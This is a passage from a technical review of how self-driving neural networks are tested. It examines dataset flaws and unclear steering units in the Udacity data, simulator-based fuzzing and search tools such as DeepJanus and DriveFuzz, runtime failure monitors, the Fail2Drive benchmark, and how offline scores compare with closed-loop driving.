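$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. Suppose that $r$ is 0.95. The 5,614 test images are then worth about 144, and the uncertainty in the average error is about six times what a simple count of images would suggest. On a test this short, a small gap between two contest entries, such as Komanda's 0.0512 and Rambo's 0.056, may come down to how each handled a few bends.

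The same similarity makes it easy to overestimate how well a network copes with new roads. Researchers commonly hold back part of the training data to check a network on pictures it has not seen. Du et al. and Valiente et al. each held back a fifth, and Chernikova et al. split the data into ten parts and held back each in turn. If someone picks a fifth of the frames at random, a held-back frame has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both its neighbours are also held back. The other 96% of held-back frames have a near-copy in the training set, taken a twentieth of a second earlier or later. With ten random parts, 99% do.

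A safer method is to hold back a continuous stretch of frames, so that only those near its ends have close neighbours in the training set. *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* did this with a second dataset, from comma.ai, taking one unbroken 5% chunk from each of its 11 clips.

Results for NVIDIA's steering network suggest how large the effect could be. Du and colleagues trained the design on the Udacity data and measured a root mean square error of 0.09 on held-back frames. In *Deep Steering*, the same design had an error of 0.1604 on the separate test video. By one measure the test video was easier, because its steering angles vary less. A program that always predicts zero has an error of 0.2077 on it, while Chernikova and colleagues give the standard deviation of the training angles as 0.27. The network's error was a third of the typical steering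 movement on held-back frames and more than three quarters of it on a new drive. The two groups prepared their images and trained their networks differently, so near-copies may not explain the whole gap.

### The missing unit of the steering label

A steering label of 1 is usually taken to mean 25 degrees. This scale comes from Tian and colleagues, who believed that the car's front wheels could turn no further than 25 degrees. If they were right, all labels would lie between −1 and 1, but Chernikova and colleagues, who adopted the same scale, report labels ranging from −2.05 to 1.9.

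Two other readings of the labels have been published. Du and colleagues made the same mistake as Oinar and Kim, believing that NVIDIA's DAVE-2 had recorded the data, and so took the labels to be 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Valiente and colleagues treat them as radians at the steering wheel. The lowest label, −2.05, means something very different under each of the three readings. The last row of the table assumes that the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, which is a common ratio.

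| Reading | What −2.05 would mean |
|---|---|
| 25 degrees per unit at the front wheels | Front wheels at 51 degrees |
| 1/r | A turning radius of 49 centimetres |
| Radians at the steering wheel | Steering wheel at 117 degrees, front wheels at about 8 degrees |

An ordinary car cannot make the first two movements. The third turns the steering wheel by about 120 degrees, which would take a car with 2.7 metres between its axles round a bend with a radius of about 20 metres. A tight corner on a mountain road could have that radius.

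The car's software also suggests that the labels give the steering wheel's angle in radians. Udacity's car recorded its data with ROS, an open-source framework through which the parts of a robot exchange messages, and its steering messages were of a type made for the Lincoln MKZ. ROS's *dbw_ford_msgs*, a package of messages for that car, includes one called *SteeringReport*, whose definition gives the steering wheel's angle in radians. This evidence is indirect, because neither the package nor the definition describes Udacity's own files, but of the three readings, only radians at the steering wheel fits the range of the labels.

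If this is right, many steering errors reported in the testing literature are smaller than they look. Komanda's error of 0.0512 would be about 3 degrees at the steering wheel and 0.2 degrees at the front wheels, rather than the 1.3 degrees that the usual reading gives. The contest ranking would stay the same because every entry used the same labels.

A wrong unit does more harm in a closed-loop test, where software converts the network's output into a movement of the wheels. With the same steering ratio, one radian at the steering wheel is 3.8 degrees at the front wheels. A simulator that reads an output of 1 as 25 degrees would turn the wheels more than six times as far as the human driver would have. The car might then leave its lane because of the conversion, even if the network's output was correct.

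### Published errors that nobody could reproduce

Ul Haq and colleagues reran Chauffeur and Komanda and measured an error of 0.092 for Chauffeur, compared with the published 0.058, and 0.058 for Komanda, compared with the published 0.048. An earlier paper by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), covered Chauffeur but not Komanda and described its result as "slightly different" from the published one.

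The Chauffeur network that researchers can download and run is noticeably worse than the one on the leaderboard. Squaring the ratio of a network's error to the always-zero score of 0.2077 gives the share of the steering that the network fails to predict. That share rises from 8% to 20% for Chauffeur and from 5% to 8% for Komanda.

The choice of test frames probably does not explain the gap between Komanda's scores of 0.048 and 0.058. Oinar and Kim report that it scored 0.0512 on the hidden part of the test. If it scored 0.048 on the remaining frames, its error on the whole video would be between 0.048 and 0.0512, not 0.058.

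The reruns also changed the networks' ranking. Autumn had the lowest error of the three at 0.049, ahead of the contest's winner. But Zhang and colleagues found that artificial rain and snow disrupted Autumn most easily, so its accuracy on the original sunny video did not predict how it would respond to altered images.

Rebuilding a network from a written description is harder still. Valiente and colleagues tried this with two designs by Du and colleagues, for which they could find no code. Even after tuning, the rebuilt versions had higher errors than Du and colleagues had published, and Valiente and colleagues left both out of some comparisons. In those comparisons, the new method therefore beat fewer rivals than the researchers had set out to test.

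### Missing pedestrians in Udacity's other dataset

Udacity also published a separate set of 15,000 images for object detection, with labeled boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. According to VentureBeat, the images come from daylight drives in and around Mountain View. The steering contest does not use them, so their faults do not affect the contest's scores.

Roboflow (2020), which makes computer-vision tools for developers, checked the Udacity images by hand and reported problems in 4,986 of them (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label. In 217 images nothing was labeled, although they contained cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians. Other labels marked objects that were not there, marked the same object twice, or were far too large. The company then released a corrected version, which Roboflow's *Udacity Self Driving Car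 Dataset* (2020) describes as having 97,942 labels in 11 classes. Roboflow gains from publicity about bad labels because its software handles such data, but anyone can compare the two versions.

A missing label can make the better of two detectors look worse. Suppose a set of test images shows 100 pedestrians, and ten of them, small figures in shadow, have no label.

- Detector A finds 90 of the 100, including nine of the unlabelled ones. The test credits it with 81 of the 90 labelled pedestrians and counts the nine others as false detections.
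- Detector B finds 85 and misses all ten in shadow. The test credits it with 85 of the 90 labelled pedestrians and no false detections.

| | Pedestrians really found | Found, according to the test | Share of detections the test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Detector B | 85% | 94% | 100% |

B scores better on both measures in the test, although it misses more people. The example is realistic because the person drawing the boxes and the network are likely to miss the same pedestrians: those who are far away, poorly lit or half hidden. These are also the pedestrians a car needs the most help detecting. If the training images have the same missing boxes, the network learns to treat a person in shadow as part of the background.

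### Bugs in driving programs and simulators

Tests on a complete driving program depend on far more code than tests on a steering model. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) went through 16,851 commits (recorded code changes) in the driving programs Apollo and Autoware and analysed 499 bugs by hand. They sorted the bugs into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. Wrongly implemented algorithms caused about 28% of the bugs and wrong configurations about 27%.

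The large share of configuration bugs matters to anyone who uses these programs as a testbed. A research group that installs Apollo has to supply settings for its own simulated car, sensors and map. If one of them is wrong, the car may brake late or cut a corner, and the group may report a fault in Apollo that exists only in its own installation. The percentages cover only bugs that developers noticed and fixed, so they do not show how many remain, and they understate how common rarely noticed kinds of bugs are.

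Simulators also have bugs, as does the software that connects them to the driving program. When a simulated car hits a kerb, the fault may be in the simulator, the connecting software or the driving program. To find out which, researchers have to replay the run and inspect the messages passed between the programs, which takes much longer than counting collisions.

Simulators can also become hard to use when their developers stop supporting them. Many researchers tested Apollo in LGSVL, a simulator from the electronics company LG that could send simulated sensor data to Apollo. LG stopped developing it at the start of 2022. Later versions of LGSVL fetched maps and vehicles from an LG web service, so when the service closed, people could still download the program but could no longer set up a test in the normal way. Some researchers wrote a replacement for the service, and others moved to CARLA.

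Neither a replacement service nor a move to CARLA fully preserves the old LGSVL results. A replacement service works only for maps and vehicles that somebody had saved. Moving a scenario to CARLA changes the road surface, the camera image and the way the car responds to the brakes. If a crash no longer occurs after the move, it may have been caused by LGSVL itself, or it may need slightly different conditions in CARLA. A group that wants to check an LGSVL study from 2021 may first have to rebuild the testbed.

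### Repeating a study after the repair

A wrong label, an unknown unit or a missing simulator means that a published result could be mistaken. Checking the result requires fixing the defect and rerunning the study, which few people do. Roboflow published corrected labels, but its report on the audit did not compare any detector's scores before and after the correction.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) did make such a comparison for nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. They studied networks that draw a map of the lanes around a car from its camera images. The cars that collected the data had driven the same streets many times, and the standard split put visits to the same street in both the training and test data. In nuScenes, more than 80% of the validation and test samples lay within five metres of a training sample, so a network could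 score well by recognising the street and recalling its lanes. When the team divided the data by location instead, the networks scored considerably lower, some by more than 45 points on a 100-point scale. An audit that looked only for missing or misplaced labels would not have detected this overlap.

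## Searches for failures inside driving simulators

Recorded datasets contain only the situations their drivers encountered, but a program can create new ones in a simulator. It can generate a bend, run the driving system through it, and use the result to generate a harder bend. Researchers call this search-based testing, or fuzzing when the program makes many small, partly random changes to its inputs. Random testing is simpler because it generates each scenario without using earlier results. A search is worth the extra complexity only if it finds more failures, or different ones, in the same time.

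Simulated drives are slow, which limits how many a search can run. A single lane-keeping test in the BeamNG simulator takes 30 to 40 seconds, according to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024). In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), Foster, Hierons and colleagues ran scenarios with traffic in CARLA that averaged about 13 minutes each, so a four-hour budget would cover 18 drives.

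### How a search loop works

A search for difficult roads repeats five steps:

1. The program writes a road as a short list of control points, which are positions on a flat map.
2. It draws a smooth curve through the points, and the simulator lays a two-lane road along the curve.
3. The driving system drives the road.
4. The program scores the drive by how close the car came to leaving its lane.
5. It keeps the roads with the worst scores, moves some of their control points, and starts again.

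Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, use this score:

$$\text{margin}=\min_t\left(\frac{w}{2}-d_t\right)$$

Here $w$ is the lane's width and $d_t$ is the distance between the car's centre and the lane's centre at time $t$. The margin is half the lane's width if the car stays at the lane's centre throughout, and negative if the car's centre crosses the edge of the lane. Unlike a plain pass or fail, the margin can guide the search before the first failure, because it separates narrow passes from easy ones.

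The following example uses invented numbers. The lane is 4 metres wide, so the largest possible margin is 2 metres. Each road is 100 metres long and has three control points, at 25, 50 and 75 metres. The program can shift each point left (positive) or right (negative).

| Round | Shifts of the three points, in metres | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, 0 | 1.4 m | Dropped |
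| 1 | 5, 0, −5 | 0.9 m | Kept |
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 1.5 m | Dropped |
| 2 | 8, 0, −5 | 0.6 m | Dropped |
| 2 | 5, 0, −9 | 0.3 m | Kept |
| 2 | 5, 3, −5 | 1.1 m | Dropped |
| 3 | 8, 0, −9 | 0.1 m | Dropped |
| 3 | 5, −3, −9 | −0.2 m | Failure, saved as a test |
| 3 | 5, 0, −16 | Not driven | Bend too tight to be a valid road |

The program found a failure after eight drives, or about five minutes of simulation. But in the first round it dropped the road with a single bump and never went back to it, although a sharper bump might have exposed a different fault. Real tools therefore keep a larger set of candidates and reward roads that differ from those already found.

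### Roads that push a car out of its lane

AsFault (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019) was an early tool for finding failures in a driving simulator. It uses a genetic algorithm to alter and recombine the best virtual roads in BeamNG over many generations until the car drives out of its lane, according to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021).

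Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar roads where the car stays in its lane on one but not the other. It gives each road a margin, which is positive if the car stays in its lane and negative if it leaves, and multiplies the two margins. If the product is negative, the pair lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe roads. A second score is higher when the two roads are more alike and when the pair differs more from those already saved.

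Riccio and Tonella tested two steering models with NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design, running ten searches for each. One model was trained on a single wavy road and the other on 30 varied roads. Each search began with 12 roads that the model could drive, kept 12 pairs at a time, and ran for 100 generations, or roughly 1,200 new roads. Each road had ten control points 25 metres apart, and the car drove at up to 15 miles an hour. If the simulator ran in real time, each road took at least 34 seconds and a full search about eleven hours.

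A search like this can nearly always find a failure if there is no limit on how sharply the road can bend, so the researchers checked the failing roads against American highway guidelines. The recommended minimum radius for a curve at 15 miles an hour is 47 feet (14.3 metres). Almost all the roads on which the well-trained model failed broke the guidelines, while the poorly trained model also failed on many roads that met them. The comparison shows a developer that only the poorly trained model needs repair, even though the search found failures in both.

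The guideline is only a rough test of whether a car can drive a road. The wavy training road follows the curve $y=10\sin(x/10)$, in metres, and its radius at each crest is only 10 metres. That breaks the guideline too, yet the simulator's autopilot drove the road to produce the training data. A failure on an "unrealistic" road may therefore be a failure on a road that a car can drive. The tests also used only flat, empty roads in clear weather, so a good result shows only that a model can handle the shape of the road.

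Since 2021, software-testing workshops have run a yearly competition for such tools. *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) describes the 2022 edition, in which the organisers compared tools on efficiency, effectiveness and the diversity of the failures they found. The organisers used two drivers, DAVE-2 and BeamNG's own driving program. BeamNG's program doesn't use a camera. It computes an ideal path from perfect knowledge of the road, so its failures reveal nothing about how a neural network interprets camera images. It also has an adjustable "risk factor" and may cut corners at high settings, so it may leave the lane only because the risk factor was set high.

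Many of the generated roads are easy and waste simulation time. In a later version of the paper that describes AsFault, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) trained a program called SDC-Scissor to predict from a road's shape whether the car would fail on it. Its best version identified 80% of the failing roads, and 65% of the roads it selected did cause a failure. If half of 100 roads cause failures, a tester using it would simulate about 62 of them and miss ten failures. The predictions were worse when the program was trained on one driving system and used on another, so a new system needs its own slow simulations for training. The competition has since covered the same problem. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools that select tests from an existing set.

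The number of failures a search finds is a very poor measure of how often a car would fail on ordinary journeys. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 32,580 simulated drives on roads from three competition tools. The car failed 12,654 of them, or 39%. But the tools had looked for difficult roads, and the team chose how far the car could leave its lane before failing so that passes and failures would be fairly balanced. Estimating the failure rate on ordinary journeys would also require accounting for how often each kind of road occurs.

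### Adding other cars and pedestrians

Searches for failures in complete driving programs usually change the traffic instead of the road. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) built AV-Fuzzer to test Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. AV-Fuzzer alters the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles with a genetic algorithm and restarts from very different scenarios so that it doesn't keep finding the same crash. The team reported five distinct types of safety violation.

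*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with CARLA. The tool started from 40 scenarios, each a simple drive between two points on a CARLA map. In every cycle it added one new car, pedestrian or slippery patch, tried several versions of it, and kept the version that made the system drive worst as the base for the next cycle. This continued until the system failed or the tool reached its limit and moved on to another starting point.

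A run fails if the car hits anything, breaks a traffic rule, or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a good reason. For runs without a failure, DriveFuzz computes a driving-quality score:

$$\text{score}=-\left(n_{\text{acc}}+n_{\text{brake}}+n_{\text{turn}}+n_{\text{over}}+n_{\text{under}}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The first three counts cover video frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning, and the next two cover frames in which the car turns more sharply or less sharply than the steering should make it. The smallest distance to another road user is $m$, and $c$ sets how much that distance matters. With $c=1$ and distances in metres, a calm drive that comes no closer than four metres to anyone scores −0.25. A drive with three frames of hard braking that passes half a metre from a cyclist scores −5, so the search would continue from the second drive.

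Because the score counts frames, one second of hard braking at 20 frames a second lowers it by 20 points, twice as much as passing ten centimetres from a pedestrian. The search could therefore favour scenarios in which the car correctly brakes hard over ones in which it nearly hits someone. This affects only which scenarios the search tries next, because the score is not used to judge whether a run fails.

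DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA. Developers had confirmed ten when the paper appeared. These counts are more useful to a developer than a crash count, because Kim and colleagues traced the failures to faults in the software.

### Reinforcement learning against random testing

The searches described so far choose a scenario before the drive begins. A testing program that uses reinforcement learning can change the scenario during the drive, for example by steering another vehicle or thickening the fog. It then receives a reward that depends on the result, and over many drives it learns which actions earn the most reward. Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) used this idea in MORLOT, which they tested on TransFuser, a driving network that combines camera and laser-scanner data. They reported that MORLOT found violations of more safety requirements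 than random testing or established search methods did.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using the same network, simulator and three routes. They gave each method 20 four-hour attempts on each route. They found a setting in MORLOT's code that changed how the program detected collisions. With the default setting, random testing counted a crash only if the computed distance between two objects reached zero. In many crashes the simulator's collision sensor fired while the distance was still slightly above zero, so random testing did not count them. MORLOT counted these crashes because its code set the distance to zero whenever the sensor fired.

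When Giamattei and colleagues let random testing use the sensors too, the advantage disappeared. The table shows the average number of violations per attempt.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT learned so little because of how it stored experience. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action $a$ in each state $s$. After an action it updates the entry:

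$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ sets how fast the program learns, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 5, and the highest entry for the new state is 10. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the entry rises to $2+0.1\,(5+9-2)=3.2$. The updated entry helps only if the program meets the same state again. MORLOT described a state by 19 variables, including exact positions, so a car at 10.01 metres was in a different state from one at 10.02 metres. The table gained a new row at almost every step, so the program could rarely use what it had learned.

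Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network and so can treat similar states alike. They also gave it a single goal, to cause a collision with the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left turn. Its reward grew as the two vehicles got closer, and on the left turn it learned to steer the front vehicle closer without causing a crash. Random actions mostly left that vehicle going straight ahead into an obstacle, where TransFuser hit it. Although the deep Q-network beat random testing on two routes, the original claim for MORLOT did not hold in a fair comparison.

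Most of the collisions also came from the same weakness, TransFuser's inability to avoid a vehicle that had stopped partly in its lane. On the straight and right-turn routes, the deep Q-network had learned to run the front vehicle into roadside objects so that the vehicle's tail blocked the lane. Twice as many collisions therefore did not reveal twice as many faults. A developer would want to know about this weakness but would need only one example of it.

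### Who caused the simulated crash

TransFuser was clearly at fault in the collisions with a stopped vehicle, because a careful driver would have stopped or gone round it. Other simulated crashes are harder to judge. For example, the collision sensor fires in the same way whether the tested car runs a red light or is hit from the side by another car that does.

DriveFuzz tries to exclude crashes that the tested system did not cause. It limits other vehicles to 20 miles an hour and pedestrians to 6, starts them all at least a few metres apart, and doesn't let anyone appear suddenly in the road. Kim and colleagues write that these limits prevent most unrealistically reckless behaviour. Some crashes that no driver could avoid are still possible. At 6 miles an hour, or 2.7 metres a second, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van two metres from the car's path reaches that path in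 about three quarters of a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers ten metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once. Some of DriveFuzz's simulated cars also drive in a straight line regardless of traffic, and one of them could hit a tested car that had properly stopped at a red light.

A more direct test of fault is whether another driver could have avoided the crash. Giamattei and colleagues describe a method by Calò and colleagues (2020) that first searches for a collision, then for different settings of the same driving system that would have prevented it. If the search finds such settings, the system could have done better. If it finds none, the crash may have been unavoidable, or the search may have missed settings that would have worked. Even an avoidable crash is not always legally the tested car's fault, since a good driver often avoids accidents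 that someone else would have caused.

### Monitors that warn before a failure

Tests before release cannot cover every situation, so some researchers add a monitor that runs while the car drives and warns when a failure seems likely. The car could then slow down or hand control to a person. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced an early example, SelfOracle, and tested it on the Udacity simulator.

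SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains on the same ordinary driving images as the steering model. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the mean squared error between the original and rebuilt pixels measures how unusual a scene is. SelfOracle tracks this error over time and warns when it exceeds a limit set from the distribution of errors in normal driving.

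The team caused failures by adding rain, snow and changes between day and night to the simulator. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds in advance. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in six seconds, which is plenty of room to stop, but the typical warning was shorter. SelfOracle scored twice as high as DeepRoad's input check on a combined measure of how many failures were caught and how many warnings were correct.

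In normal driving, its rate of needless warnings was 1%. If a monitor updated its output every second, that rate would mean 36 needless warnings an hour. A driver would soon start ignoring them, and a car that braked at every warning could cause accidents.

The main criticism of SelfOracle, made in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that it uses no information from inside the steering model. Its autoencoder can flag a new billboard as unusual even when the billboard doesn't affect the steering. It may also give no warning on an ordinary bend that the steering model has learned badly, because the bend resembles the training images. ThirdEye, a later monitor, instead examines which parts of the image influenced the steering.

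The 2024 paper measures how uncertain the steering model is. In one version, the car runs the same network several times with different neurons switched off at random. In the other, called a deep ensemble, it runs several separately trained networks. The monitor warns if three networks output steering angles of 2, −6 and 9 degrees, but not if they output 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 degrees. Both versions gave warnings several seconds ahead and did better than SelfOracle and ThirdEye in the Udacity simulator. The ensemble caught most failures without any false alarms. Like DeepXplore, it would miss a mistake that all its networks share.

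### How much newer driving networks depend on familiar scenes

Researchers now mostly compare end-to-end systems on fixed sets of CARLA scenarios. Bench2Drive, a widely used set by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of situation, such as a parked car in the lane or a pedestrian stepping out. Each route contains one main difficulty, so a failure is easier to trace than on a long drive. The driving score starts from the share of the route the car completes and falls with each collision or traffic offence. The success rate counts only routes the car finishes in time without a collision or offence.

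Recent systems score above 80 out of 100 on Bench2Drive. But they usually train on the same kinds of scenario as the test uses, with the same few models of cars, cones and pedestrians, so they may have memorised what to do when a certain cone appears. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built *Fail2Drive* to measure this with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and traffic settings, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other contains a change that the systems have not trained on, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a person.

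The tests covered seven learned systems and a rule-based driver, each run three times. The rule-based driver and PlanT 2.0 receive the true positions of objects from the simulator, while the others rely on sensors.

| System | Bench2Drive driving score | Success on unchanged routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
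| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The average success rate of the seven learned systems fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. Gerstenecker and colleagues report a drop of 22.8%, which is the average of each system's fall relative to its own earlier success rate. PlanT 2.0 had the best success rate of the seven on the unchanged routes and lost the most, although it did not need to recognise anything in an image. Its failures must therefore come from how it had learned to respond to objects rather than from how it saw them.

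When the team removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score (the harmonic mean of the driving score and success rate) fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the warning sign was removed instead. Both systems seem to have learned to change lanes in response to one particular object rather than to a blocked lane. With pedestrians walking along the road ahead, SimLingo had a collision in 87% of runs. Its written explanations of its driving often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

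The size of the drop depended on the kind of change. Across the four strongest systems, the combined score fell by 7% when the car had to brake for something ahead that looked different. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when it needed an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

The 54% partly reflects how the team paired the routes. The route with the blocked road and the one with pedestrians in the lane are each paired with the same road left empty. Driving down an empty road is much easier than stopping and waiting for a minute, so the drop reflects a harder task as well as an unfamiliar scene. The pairs that swap a person for an animal, or turn a parked car sideways, measure more cleanly how much a system depends on familiar scenes.

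The rule-based driver completed 95% of the changed routes, which shows that they are possible. But the team had extended it to handle exactly these scenarios, and it did not have to detect the obstacles itself. In one scenario, a wall across the road is covered with a full-size photograph of a road. The four strongest systems all drove into it, including TransFuser++, whose laser scanner measures distance and should have detected the wall. For the camera-only systems, it is less clear that any driver with the same images could have stopped in time.

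## Comparisons of scores on recorded data with driving in simulation

Scoring a network on stored images is much quicker than having it drive in a simulator. A single scenario in the PreScan simulator took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes. If a small error on recorded images reliably meant a safe drive, researchers could skip most of their simulations, and the many published results on recorded roads would be good evidence about driving. Several teams have checked whether it does by testing the same networks on recorded data and in simulation.

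### Ninety scenarios tested offline and in a closed loop

Ul Haq and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three entries from Udacity's 2016 contest. They described each scenario by 32 attributes of the road, the car, the weather and the surroundings. These attributes have billions of combinations, so the team generated 90 scenarios that together include every possible pair of values, such as snow and a curved road, at least once.

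For the offline test, the simulator produced a video of a car following the road and calculated the correct steering angle for each image from the road's shape. The team ran each network on the video and computed its mean absolute error. They accepted an error below 0.1, which they interpreted as 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, each network drove the car through the scenario. The team divided the car's largest distance from the lane centre by 1.5 metres, the distance at which they consider a car to have left its lane, and accepted any result below 0.7, or about one metre.

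The networks had learned to steer from real video, but in both tests they saw only simulated images. To find out whether this mattered, the team generated 100 sunny scenarios and matched 92 of them with stretches of Udacity's test video that had similar steering angles. A network's errors on the simulated and real images differed on average by 0.027 for Autumn, 0.023 for Komanda and 0.080 for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute. That conclusion is generous for Chauffeur, because its two errors differed by more than 0.1, the total error the offline test allows, in a third of the pairs, and the error on the simulated images was always larger. The team suggests that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real images.

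The table shows how many of the 90 scenarios each network passed and failed.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed closed-loop | Failed offline, passed closed-loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests gave conflicting results in 45.5% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In 150 of these 152 cases, the offline test passed a network that then steered the car too far from the lane centre.

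### Whether a large offline error always meant a failure

Ul Haq and colleagues also claim that large offline errors always led to severe safety violations, but their table has two exceptions, one for Autumn and one for Komanda. Both were close to the limits, and the team found that the cars had stayed near the lane centre only because the road was short.

The claim is also weaker than it looks because the networks failed most of the scenarios in the closed loop. Chauffeur failed 80% and the other two networks failed 84%, so almost any group of scenarios would consist mostly of failures. Chauffeur failed all 15 scenarios in which its offline error was large, but 15 scenarios picked at random would include 12 failures on average, and all 15 would be failures about 2.5% of the time. A result as lopsided as Komanda's 23 failures out of 24 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Autumn's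 36 out of 37 is better evidence, with a probability of about 0.4%.

For Autumn at least, a large offline error was a sign that the network would fail in the closed loop. But the networks also failed there in between 75% and 80% of the scenarios they had passed offline, so a small offline error was little evidence of safe driving.

The high failure rate also makes the percentages of disagreement hard to interpret. A useless rule that fails every network in every scenario would agree with the closed-loop test in 80 to 84% of cases, while the real offline test agreed in only 37 to 54%. A stricter offline limit would have improved the real test's agreement by making it fail more cases, as the useless rule does.

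The paper does not explain why the networks failed so often. Many scenarios had snow, rain or fog, which Udacity's training video lacks. The undocumented unit of the steering labels may also have contributed, since a simulator that reads them on the wrong scale turns the wheels too far.

### Where the limit of 2.5 degrees comes from

Ul Haq and colleagues chose the offline limit to correspond to the closed-loop one. They assumed a speed of 30 kilometres an hour and a reaction time of 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver, and calculated that a steering error of about 2.5 degrees would move the car one metre off the lane centre. They do not show the calculation, so the arithmetic in the rest of this passage is a reconstruction.

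At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers $s=22.5$ metres in 2.7 seconds. If the car points 2.5 degrees away from the direction of the lane and drives straight on, its sideways drift is

$$s\tan(2.5^\circ)=22.5\times 0.0437\approx 1.0\text{ metre}$$

This matches their figure. But the networks output a steering angle, and a car whose wheels stay turned follows a curve, not a straight line. For a car with a distance $L$ between its axles and its front wheels turned by $\delta$, the drift is roughly

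$$\frac{s^2\tan\delta}{2L}$$

With $L=2.8$ metres and $\delta=2.5$ degrees, the drift is about 3.9 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. If the 2.5 degrees are instead the angle of the steering wheel, and the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, $\delta$ is only a sixth of a degree.

| What is wrong by 2.5 degrees | Drift after 22.5 metres |
|---|---|
| The car's direction | 1.0 m |
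| The front wheels | 3.9 m |
| The steering wheel | 0.26 m |

If the labels give the angle of the front wheels, a steady error of about 0.65 degrees would move the car one metre. The offline limit would then be about four times too loose, and some of the 150 missed failures would be due to the choice of limit. Ul Haq and colleagues write that halving the limit changes the counts but leaves many disagreements. The rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane centre, which does not depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

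### How small steering errors add up

In one example from Ul Haq and colleagues, the network's steering error was below one degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. They explain that small errors accumulate as the car drives. According to the formula for a curved path, the drift grows with the square of the distance, so a car with its front wheels one degree off drifts about 8 centimetres in the first 5 metres and 1.25 metres in the first 20.

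Drift also changes the camera's view. When the car has drifted half a metre, the network receives a slightly unfamiliar picture and may respond with a larger error, which makes the next picture even more unfamiliar. The offline video contains no pictures from a drifting car.

If researchers knew in advance when tests on recorded data and in simulation would agree, they could skip the simulator in those cases. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such conditions with a program that learns simple rules from labelled examples, and ran further scenarios to check each rule. The best rule for predicting agreement was that Chauffeur's two results would match on a straight road with pavement beside it, and it was right only 71% of the time. For Autumn, a curved road predicted disagreement with 95% accuracy. The rules differed between networks, so researchers could not apply them to a new one.

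They make an exception for networks that only warn the driver rather than steer. These networks' errors can't move the car, so an offline test may be enough.

### Offline measures that track driving better

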